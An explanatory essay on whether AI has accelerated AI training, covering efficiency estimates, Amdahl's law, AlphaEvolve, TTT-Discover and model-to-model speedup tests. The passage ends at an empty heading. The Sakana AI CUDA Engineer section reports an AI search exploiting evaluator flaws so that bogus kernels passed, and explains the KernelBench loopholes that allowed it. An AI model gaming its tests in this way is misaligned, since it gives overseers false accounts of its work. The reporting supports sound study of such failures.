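# Has AI Sped Up the Training of AI? Isolated Gains and Compounding Improvement

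## Isolated, recurring and compounding gains

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a huge number of examples and is then trained further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release more capable models every few months. People used to do nearly all the work of building them, but AI systems now do a good part of it, including most of the programming at Anthropic. People have long asked whether such help would speed up AI development once or keep accelerating it. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Some recorded gains are far more modest, around 1% of the cost of one training run. The effect of such a gain over several years depends on whether it is a single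 saving, recurs with each new model, or helps produce a bigger saving next time.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and the training pipeline is everything that turns data and computing power ("compute") into a finished model. Developers first gather text, much of it from the web, remove the poor material, and add text written by experts or other models. AI can help filter the data and can also supply it. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Developers must train the larger model first, so distillation lets them reproduce existing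 capabilities with less compute but does not advance the frontier.

Researchers also have to choose the training settings: the layout of the neural network, the rule that adjusts its parameters, and the balance between the size of the network and the amount of data. A full run costs too much for trial and error, so they test ideas on small models and hope the results hold for large ones. This search uses most of the research compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

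The large run then begins with pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers track it with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The arithmetic is done by kernels, which are small, heavily used programs that each carry out one operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying matrices. A faster kernel shortens every run that uses it, so Google DeepMind used its coding agent AlphaEvolve to look for faster ones.

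Large training runs also break. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the company's model, Claude, access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days.

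Post-training comes next and relies largely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers are still learning how to build good tasks with reliable scoring, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could help design them.

Researchers working on any of these stages must also decide which experiments to run, how to interpret the results and what to try next. In April 2026 Anthropic reported giving Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People still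 chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

AI has helped least with choosing a research direction. Favaro and Clark took 129 moments at which a human researcher had taken a detour, and asked various models to suggest a next step instead. A Claude judge preferred the suggestion of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, 64% of the time, but this figure compares the model only with researchers' poor choices. On 127 other moments, at which the human's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI generally to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as with faster code, and less where it takes many, as with a new network architecture.

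### Algorithmic efficiency and its background growth

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If reaching last year's capability takes a third of the compute this year, efficiency has tripled. Despite the name, both better data and better algorithms raise it. Efficiency gains also multiply with growth in hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5x a year. With efficiency also growing 3x a year, developers' effective compute grows about 15x a year.

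The most common estimate is 3x. Ho and colleagues reached it in 2024 with a statistical model of published language models, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker got a similar figure in 2025. Other methods give different estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses combined benchmark scores. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares small models trained with and without particular innovations. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) examines how quickly the cost of matching an existing capability level falls.

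| Estimate | Growth per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | Pretraining |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3x to 3.5x | 2x to 40x | Mostly pretraining |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6x | 1x to 50x | Mostly pretraining |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10x | 2x to 50x | All training |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 1.5x at small scale, 2.5x at the frontier | | Pretraining |
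| MIRI | 60x | | Catching up with existing models |

The ranges are enormous, mainly because companies seldom disclose how much compute a model took, and a trend line may be based on a handful of models. The agreement around 3x is also less solid than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that three well-known figures of roughly 3x to 4x a year describe quite different things, one of which is the falling cost of running a finished model.

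Gains of 3x a year may not reflect a stream of discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations behind the 2024 estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Those they tested on small models explained less than 10x, and others from the literature explained less than another 10x. Most of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer that current models use, and a correction to the balance between network size and data. They conclude that efficiency can appear to rise every year because developers scale up old ideas, even if nobody finds a new one. However, their experiments stopped at around 10^18 operations, and the conclusion extrapolates to 10^23, 100,000 times as many. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut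 against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the effect exists but thinks it is small in the figures that matter, because AI companies probably measure their progress afresh every few months.

The estimates in the table rest on older models, and the background rate of improvement may also have changed since then. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

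An estimate of 3x a year is still good enough for judging the size of a small gain. If an AI system cuts training time by 1%, efficiency rises by a factor of 1/0.99, or about 1.0101. At 3x a year, ordinary progress produces the same gain in ln(1.0101)/ln(3) of a year, or a little over three days. At 10x a year, it takes a day and a half. At 1.6x, the rate Gundlach finds in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* for small models of fixed size on fixed data, it takes about eight days. A 1% saving can therefore be worth a lot of money on an expensive run but hardly change when the next model arrives.

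### One per cent over ten generations

A model generation is one frontier model and the development cycle that produced it. An isolated gain improves the pipeline once and does not lead to further improvements. Recurring gains are improvements of similar size in each generation. In compounding acceleration, growth speeds up because each generation's gains make the next generation's larger or quicker to arrive.

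For example, a pipeline might start with an efficiency of 1 and make a first gain of 1%. If the gain is isolated, there are no further gains. If it recurs, each generation adds another 1%. If it compounds, the gain doubles each generation, to 2%, 4%, 8% and so on.

| Efficiency after generation | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated gain | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Recurring gains | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
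| Compounding acceleration | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.34 | 2.91 | 144 |

The recurring row shows growth at a constant rate, which is not acceleration. Each 1% gain applies to a slightly larger base, so the absolute increase grows every time, as it does with money in a savings account at a fixed interest rate. Efficiency that triples every year for ten years ends up 59,049 times higher without having accelerated. Acceleration means the rate itself rises, either because each generation brings a larger gain or because the generations come closer together.

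The row for a real improvement depends on what it affects. A faster kernel lets a developer train the same model for less money. The developer can spend the saving on more experiments, which creates some feedback, but 1% more compute will not make the next model noticeably better at speeding up kernels. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a change to one component need not improve a system's ability to do research. A gain compounds only if it improves that ability or shortens the cycle.

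Some work recurs without adding up to growth. Byrnes imagines a company whose chips do useful arithmetic 60% of the time. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the figure falls to 40%. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60% through clever programming, a 1.5x improvement. They will have to do something similar after the next purchase, but the company is no more efficient than when it started.

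The doubling in the last row is an illustration and is unrealistic over ten generations, since the tenth gain would be 512%. Each component can improve only so far. A kernel that already reaches half of the chip's possible speed can at most double, so Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI makes one part more efficient until the other parts limit the whole. Gains also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the innovations they had tested individually, they measured a 7.9x improvement, while multiplying the separate results predicted 21.7x. Even the 1.10 in the recurring row holds only if the ten savings do not interfere with one another.

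It also assumes that a 1% gain stays equally easy to find. In practice, developers have put in more effort every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 2x to 3x a year in the staff of frontier laboratories and about 3.3x a year in the stock of AI chips. Working out how strong the feedback from AI would have to be to sustain or accelerate growth without such increases requires some mathematics.

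### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Much of the public argument about these possibilities uses the term "recursive self-improvement", and people often mean different things by it without noticing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, categorized the current uses in a research note. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, use the term for any feedback in which a model's capabilities help improve models. In that sense, recursive self-improvement is clearly under way, and even one kernel that a model made 1% faster would qualify. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, which is compounding acceleration. Favaro and Clark use it to mean full autonomy, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor.

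*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Clark distinguishing two of these meanings, a "maximalist" version, in which an AI autonomously designs its successors, and a "prosaic" one, "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves". A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, makes a different distinction, between AI researchers that replace human ones and build other, better systems ("easy") and an AI that rebuilds itself while keeping its memories and goals ("hard").

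Autonomy and acceleration are separate, and most of the confusion comes from conflating them. Good inferred an intelligence explosion from machines that can design machines. Cunningham and colleagues object that fully automated research could still slow down if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. Progress could also accelerate in a laboratory where people set every goal, if each model raised their productivity by a larger margin than the last. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the disputed term and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI speeds up AI progress with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. This question is more useful because its answer could be measured.

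### Telling the three apart

Recurring gains produce growth at a constant rate, which appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale. An isolated gain adds a small step to the line, after which the old slope resumes. If AI begins to add a recurring gain to what people were already achieving, the line bends once and then stays straight at a steeper slope. For a year or so, this looks exactly like the start of compounding. Compounding requires the slope to keep rising, so evidence for it has to span several generations of AI.

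Compounding is also hard to detect early. In the ten-generation example, the recurring and compounding cases are at 1.03 and 1.07 after three generations. If a generation takes six months, background growth at 3x a year multiplies efficiency by about 5.2 over the same period, and no existing estimate is precise enough to detect a 4% difference against that growth.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to past scores, including a straight line and a hyperbola that grows ever steeper, and compares how well each predicts data left out of the fit. This is a sensible test of the curve's shape, but a good fit for the hyperbola would not show what caused the acceleration. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A company that uses so much more AI labour may speed up even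 if its newest model is no better than the previous one at finding improvements.

The more direct test is to give successive models the same improvement task and the same budget. Gains of equal size from model to model suggest recurrence. Compounding requires larger gains from each new model, and if those appear, the next step is to check whether they went into a successor that was itself better at research. Outsiders can't check this without records that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models since 2024, efficiency measured at several scales, the share of technical advances that AI produced, and how research spending is split between people, experiments and running AI researchers. They found almost no public data on the cost of running AI researchers.

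## Speedups of single components

Gains in one component of the training pipeline are the easiest to document, because engineers can time the component before and after a change. Google has reported such gains for several years. In 2021 its researchers described in *Nature* a reinforcement-learning system that laid out the blocks of a computer chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google used the system for its own AI chips, called TPUs, but other chip-design researchers disputed that it beat existing tools. In 2022 DeepMind presented AlphaTensor, which searched for ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications. According to *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025), DeepMind has since conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end, because nobody managed to extend it to other problems.

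### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind announced a much more general system, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. It can work on any problem whose solutions take the form of computer code that another program can score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that runs as follows:

1. Engineers supply a working program, mark the parts that may change, and write an evaluator, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores.
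2. The system picks an earlier program as the parent and a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. Language models propose changes to the parent. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, supplies many ideas, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones.
4. The system applies each change and runs the evaluator. Cheap tests come first, so that only promising programs reach the expensive ones. Evaluating a single program can take around 100 compute-hours.
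5. The system stores the new program with its score and starts again.

*AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) explains that better-performing code becomes the parent of the next round. Only the stock of programs improves during the search, while the language models do not change.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of samples from a language model and did no better with a larger one. AlphaEvolve needs thousands and benefits from stronger models. When Novikov and colleagues restricted it to a single small model, it found worse algorithms for multiplying matrices. Gains could therefore compound, since a better Gemini improves AlphaEvolve, which helps to train Gemini. However, they ran that comparison on a mathematical problem, not on the kernels used in training.

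### What Google gained

The result closest to training concerns a kernel that multiplies matrices for Gemini, Google's main family of language models. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and many details of the chip. Engineers used to search for a good size for every shape or write a general rule by hand. AlphaEvolve evolved such a rule, scoring candidates by the kernel's running time on real TPUs. It could change only the tiling, not the underlying mathematics, so it could not gain speed by computing the wrong answer.

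Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, ran the search on half of them and tested the resulting rule on the other half. The rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%. The work took days instead of several months.

Much of the publicity went to a method that did not contribute to the 1%. It multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Davis doubts that it has much practical value, because multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers.

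The 0.7% figure comes from Google's data centres. A scheduling program called Borg assigns jobs to machines, and a machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors that no job can use. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the available machines. It beat the existing formula in a simulator, on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and measurements after deployment confirmed the result. Novikov and colleagues write that the formula "continuously recovers" 0.7% of Google's computing resources. This is a one-time increase in usable capacity, since the formula frees the same 0.7% every day.

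AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a kernel for the operation that a Transformer uses to relate parts of a text to one another. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the white paper, reports a gain of up to 32.5%. A compiler had already heavily optimised this code, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. But the optimised configuration came from a model that Google was running for users, so the figure is for inference (running finished models), not training.

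The chip result is the weakest of the four. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU, and Google's designers accepted the change. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement.

### Amdahl's law

A 23% speedup in an important kernel made training only 1% faster because the kernel takes up a small part of training time. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the general argument in 1967, and it is now called Amdahl's law.

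Suppose that a process takes one unit of time and that one component accounts for a fraction *p* of it. If the component becomes *s* times as fast, it takes *p*/*s*, while everything else still takes 1 − *p*. So

new time = (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

time saved = *p* × (1 − 1/*s*)

As *s* grows, 1/*s* shrinks towards zero and the saving approaches *p*, so a developer can never save more time than the component originally took.

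Google published the speedup *s* (1.23x) and the saving (1%) but not *p*, which the formula gives as 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23), or about 5.3%. Even an infinitely fast version of the kernel would save only 5.3% of Gemini's training time. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, a common estimate, that saving equals about 18 days of progress.

The 5.3% is approximate because Google rounded its figures. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel took between 2.7% and 8% of the time. If "23% faster" means that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, the share is 4.3%. The share is small in each case. The table gives the saving for components of different sizes.

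| Component's share of the time | 1.23x faster | 2x faster | 10x faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 4.7% | 12.5% | 22.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 25% | 45% | 50% |

The formula assumes that the components run one after another. But AI chips often move data while they calculate, and a kernel that finishes early may have to wait for its next batch of data, which makes the saving smaller.

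Amdahl's law also makes it hard to repeat a gain on the same component. If AlphaEvolve made the Gemini kernel 1.23x faster two more times, the next speedup would save about 0.8% of the remaining training time and the one after about 0.7%, because the kernel takes up a smaller share each time. To save 1% with every model generation, Google would have to keep finding other components to improve. The law allows this, since doubling the speed of ten components that each take 5% of the time saves 25% in total. AlphaEvolve's generality, which AlphaTensor lacked, therefore matters more than any one of its results.

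The saving in engineers' time may matter more than the 1%. New chips and model designs need freshly tuned kernels, so cutting months of tuning to days could help every time. But the same arithmetic applies to a development project. If the next Gemini is held up by a lack of data or a free cluster, tuning its kernels faster won't make it arrive sooner. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that the feedback loops for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve take months.

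### Later gains at Google

In December 2025, seven months after AlphaEvolve was announced, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria repeated the same figures of 23% and 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, gives no new figure for Gemini training. Neither does *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), which announced the product's general release in July. All three are promotional posts, and Google would probably advertise a large further reduction in Gemini's training time. The lack of a newer figure is therefore evidence against one, but only weak evidence, since a company in a close race may prefer to keep its training efficiency secret.

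The posts show that Google kept using AlphaEvolve, which by May 2026 was a regular tool in the design of TPUs. In two days it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also made Google's database, Spanner, write 20% less surplus data. These gains were in different parts of Google's infrastructure, and the posts do not convert them into savings on a training run.

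AlphaEvolve's largest reported training speedup comes from a customer, the payments company Klarna, which used it to double the throughput of one of its biggest training pipelines while improving the model's quality. The search took three weeks and went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs. By Amdahl's law, the parts that AlphaEvolve changed must have taken at least half of the training time. Klarna's engineers describe "deep architectural rewrites", so AlphaEvolve redesigned the model as well as speeding up its code. Klarna's pipeline probably also had more room for improvement than Google's, because Google employs specialists to tune the kernels for Gemini.

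Google has since built another system, described in *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), that uses language models to write TPU kernels. *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026) reports that it made eight production kernels 2.32 times as fast on average as the versions people had written. On a broader set of 50 test tasks, the average speedup was 1.58x. How much training time a 2.32x speedup saves again depends on the kernels' share of that time. If they take 5% of a run, it saves about 3%, and if they take 30%, it saves 17%. AI has clearly found large kernel speedups at Google more than once. To show a recurring gain in the whole pipeline, we would need training savings from successive Gemini models, but these sources report only one such saving, from May 2025.

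### GPT-5.6 Sol and its speculator

OpenAI has described a model running a small but complete training process. Language models produce text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and normally need one pass through the whole network for each token. To reduce the number of passes, developers add a speculator, a small draft model that guesses the next several tokens. The large model checks all the guesses in a single pass and keeps those it accepts. Better guesses let the large model produce more text per pass.

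According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model of July 2026, improved its own speculator, the draft model used to speed up text generation. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features. It then launched and monitored the training, and intervened without human help when hardware failed or the training became unstable. The new speculator raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%, so the same amount of text takes more than 13% less computation. Sol also rewrote many of the kernels that run the model. These rewrites and other kernel work together cut OpenAI's serving costs by 20%.

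Designing experiments and looking after a training run are a larger part of AI research than choosing a tile size, so this result is more impressive than the Gemini kernel. But the task was favourable, since a speculator is small enough to train many times and the number of accepted guesses gives a quick and reliable score.

All of these savings are in inference. They could still help build the next model, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate a huge number of attempts, and AI agents that do research also need inference. If the gain carried over fully, OpenAI could run about 15% more of this work on the same chips. OpenAI gives no figure for either effect. By "these wins compound", it means that savings in different layers of the system add to one another, not that each model finds bigger savings than the last.

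### TTT-Discover and the value of a kernel record

In AlphaEvolve the language models stay fixed while the programs improve. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) lets the model learn during the search. Its method, TTT-Discover, takes gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to use, and trains it on its own attempts at a single problem. A run has 50 rounds of 512 attempts each and costs about $500. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but here only the best attempt counts, so the training gives extra weight to the most successful attempts, even if the average falls.

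They tested it on past competitions run by GPU MODE, a community of kernel programmers. One was for TriMul, an operation in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The table shows running times in microseconds on four chips. The third column gives the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model without learning.

| Chip | Best human entry | Same model, no learning | TTT-Discover |
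|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,531 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,039 | 3,255 | 914 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,516 | 4,902 | 1,556 |

The model lost to the best human on all four chips without learning, but with learning it won on all of them, by a factor of two on the A100 and by 18% on the H100. The competition's organisers reviewed the kernels and found that they used a similar strategy to the best human entries but executed it better. The kernels combined many small operations to avoid moving data back and forth, and left the heavy matrix multiplication to Nvidia's or AMD's own library. They also stored some numbers at lower precision. The competition allowed this, but the organisers warned that it might make a full workload numerically unstable.

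The second competition was for a kernel for an operation that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses to run its language models. TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human on this kernel, which is more relevant to language models than the one it succeeded on in the first competition.

The learning doesn't carry over either, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues train the model to solve one problem and don't try to make it generalise. There is feedback within a run, as better attempts train the model to make better attempts, but the run produces a kernel rather than a model that is better at writing kernels in general.

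Others soon beat the H100 record. *Aster* (2026) reports 1,114 microseconds after 70 rounds of search, a 4% improvement. Those rounds started with the best program from 94 earlier rounds, so the figure of 70 slightly understates the search involved. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), in which a small model guides the search, reports 1,129 microseconds, but its tests ran in a different software environment, where TTT-Discover's kernel took 1,262 microseconds instead of 1,161. With a newer version of the compiler, the same kernel took 1,164. That 8% difference from software alone is about half of TTT-Discover's original lead over the best human on that chip. Kernel records from different papers are hard to compare unless someone reruns both kernels on the same machine.

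### The Sakana AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. It translated operations written in PyTorch, the standard programming library for neural networks, into kernels for Nvidia chips, then improved the kernels with an evolutionary search much like AlphaEvolve's. The company claimed that common operations ran 10 to 100 times as fast as in PyTorch (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

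Outsiders could not reproduce the speedups. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reports that a Twitter user examined the kernels and found that some were bogus. Sakana then admitted that some kernels had passed without having their answers checked, because its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator. The company apologised and promised to revise its paper. The search itself had worked correctly. It looked for the fastest program that the evaluator would accept, which favoured programs that skipped the work.

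The tasks came from KernelBench, a public benchmark, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) explains how easily a wrong kernel could pass the benchmark's tests. KernelBench ran the reference kernel before the new one, so the new kernel could reuse the reference kernel's answer instead of calculating its own. For some tasks, the random test inputs made no difference to the answer. One task applies the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one, and then takes the average. The average of *n* shares is always 1/*n*, so a kernel could ignore its input and return a constant.

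In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Sakana's Lange, Sun and colleagues later tested a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x. When they removed the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49x. Some of the fake speedups had been as high as 120x. The researchers also built a stricter benchmark with more varied inputs, on which the system still beat PyTorch by up to 2.5x.

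That best figure is for the forward pass, in which a network calculates its output. Gains were smaller on the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the network's parameters. Training requires both passes, unlike running a finished model, which requires only the forward pass, so tests of forward kernels alone tend to overstate the benefit to training.

Generated code that games its tests remained a problem after this episode. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares against Sakana's published kernels only after screening out any that game the test or merely call PyTorch. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* calls such cheating a central failure mode of systems that improve code in a loop, and studies it across thousands of runs with three frontier models.

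Google's kernel result is more credible than Sakana's because Google also measured the effect on Gemini's training time. A fake speedup can score well on a benchmark, but it will not shorten a training run that still produces a working model. Measurements across Google's machines similarly support the scheduling result. Neither TTT-Discover's kernels nor Aster's have been comparably tested in a large training run.

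### Details that announcements omit

Even a real speedup is hard to use as evidence about the pace of AI development, because companies usually publish the gain without the information needed to predict the next one.

| Result | Cost of the search | Failed attempts | Baseline | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini kernel, 23% | Days of experiments; compute not published | Not published | Rule written by Google's experts | In production |
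| GPT-5.6 speculator, over 15% | Hundreds of experiments; compute not published | Not published | Earlier draft model | Serving GPT-5.6 |
| TTT-Discover's TriMul kernels | About $500 per run | All attempted problems reported | Best human competition entries | Code released |

The cost of the search matters least for the largest developers. On a training run that costs $100 million, a 1% saving is worth $1 million, and a search a thousand times as expensive as TTT-Discover's would still pay for itself. The cost matters more for small developers, and for gains that apply to only one kernel on one chip. Human time is harder to estimate. Davis asks how many hours people spent setting up AlphaEvolve's problems and how many different settings they tried, and Google has published neither number. Engineers also have to review the resulting code before deploying it.

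Failed attempts matter much more for judging whether such gains will recur. Novikov and colleagues describe four engineering successes at Google. If Google tried five problems, the method is dependable and another gain next year is likely, but if it tried a hundred, those four may have been the easy ones. They give a rough success rate only for mathematics, where AlphaEvolve beat the best known answer on about 20% of more than 50 problems. Davis points out that they listed only the problems where it did so, so outsiders can't see what the others had in common.

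Differences in baseline strength explain much of the spread between 1% and 100x. Sakana compared its kernels with PyTorch code that runs each operation separately, which a competent engineer could often improve quickly. Klarna started from its own pipeline. Google started from the work of specialists, and GPU MODE's competitions set a public standard that many people had tried to beat. Gains shrink as the baseline improves, and frontier laboratories already have strong baselines.

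Later use is the least documented. The scheduling formula had been in production for over a year by May 2025, but Google has not reported whether the tiling rule still helped on its next chip or next Gemini model, or whether engineers had to replace it. If they did, the replacement may only have restored the old level of efficiency, as in Byrnes's example of the company that keeps buying chips. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for the combined effect of such discoveries in public records of optimisation, including a contest in small-scale language-model training to which AI has contributed. It calls the lack of a clear acceleration "somewhat of a puzzle", given how cheaply TTT-Discover achieved its results, and suggests that companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret.

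## The same optimisation task given to successive models

AlphaEvolve, GPT-5.6 Sol and TTT-Discover worked on different problems with different budgets, so their results can't show whether newer models find larger gains than older ones. A direct comparison requires giving every new model the same task. Even then, better results would only be evidence that models are getting better at improving training code, not that real training has improved. A model could do far better than its predecessor on the task without making the company's next training run much cheaper.

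### Anthropic's code-speedup test

Anthropic gives every model it releases the same optimisation task. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2, so the 52x result reflects only what was possible in spring 2026.

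The table converts these speedups into running times, for starting code that takes 100 minutes.

| Who optimised the code | Speedup | New running time | Time removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 3x | 33 minutes | 67% |
| Skilled human, four to eight hours | 4x | 25 minutes | 75% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 52x | 1.9 minutes | 98% |

Opus 4 had already removed 67 of the 100 minutes, and Mythos Preview removed another 31, so the later progress looks smaller in minutes than in multiples. But the multiple matters more to someone who wants to run many experiments, because 52 runs now fit into the time one used to take.

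Anthropic warns in a footnote that the result "should not be read as a real-world training speedup", because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. A 52x speedup is possible only if at least 98% of the original running time was avoidable. Code for a frontier training run almost certainly has far less waste. If a company's chips do useful arithmetic 40% of the time, as in Byrnes's example, even using them perfectly would make the same calculation only 2.5 times as fast. Google's specialists had left room for a 23% speedup in the Gemini kernel, and that speedup shortened training by 1%.

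Each model in Anthropic's test also starts from the same slow code, whereas a production pipeline keeps earlier improvements. If Opus 4 had already made some production code 3 times as fast, a successor that brought the total speedup to 52x would add a factor of about 17. The next model would then start from code with most of the waste removed. The test is good evidence that newer models are better at finding improvements, which compounding requires. But a better optimiser can still deliver a smaller gain if earlier models have already made the easy improvements.

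Anthropic considers the comparison between models, and between models and people, more informative than the absolute speedup. That seems right, and a rise from 3x to 52x is too large to be noise. However, Anthropic doesn't report how much time or compute each model used, so part of the rise could come from longer searches. It also doesn't describe any screening for code that exploits flaws in the checks, as the code behind the false speedups from Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer did. The human figure is only the time a person needs to reach 4x, not the speedup that person could reach in a month.

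### RE-Bench and longer budgets

METR compared people with AI agents built on an earlier generation of models over different lengths of time. For *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues built seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research, including speeding up a kernel, running an experiment on how performance changes with a model's size, and fine-tuning a small language model to answer questions. Every participant, human or AI, got a starting solution, a machine with one to six Nvidia H100 chips and a way to score their progress.

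Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. Of these, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat METR's strong reference solutions. The agents used OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024.

With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, split across several attempts with only the best one counted, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

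The agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts did. Most of these solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent, and both models wrote a kernel that beat those of all nine experts who tried that task. Counting only the best attempt suits agents that work this way. The experts made better use of additional time, so a ranking after two hours was little help in predicting the ranking after a week. METR has since looked for a similar crossover measured in money instead of time. This is the expenditure horizon, the budget at which human work becomes better value than an AI agent on the same optimisation problem.

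RE-Bench is now mainly of historical interest, since the models it tested are two years old. It still affects how to read Anthropic's test, which uses four to eight hours of human work as its reference point. In RE-Bench, the agents of 2024 lost their lead over humans in that range. Mythos Preview achieved far more than a person would in that time, but Anthropic's comparison doesn't show how it would fare against an expert, or a team, with several weeks to spend.

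### Post-training a small model

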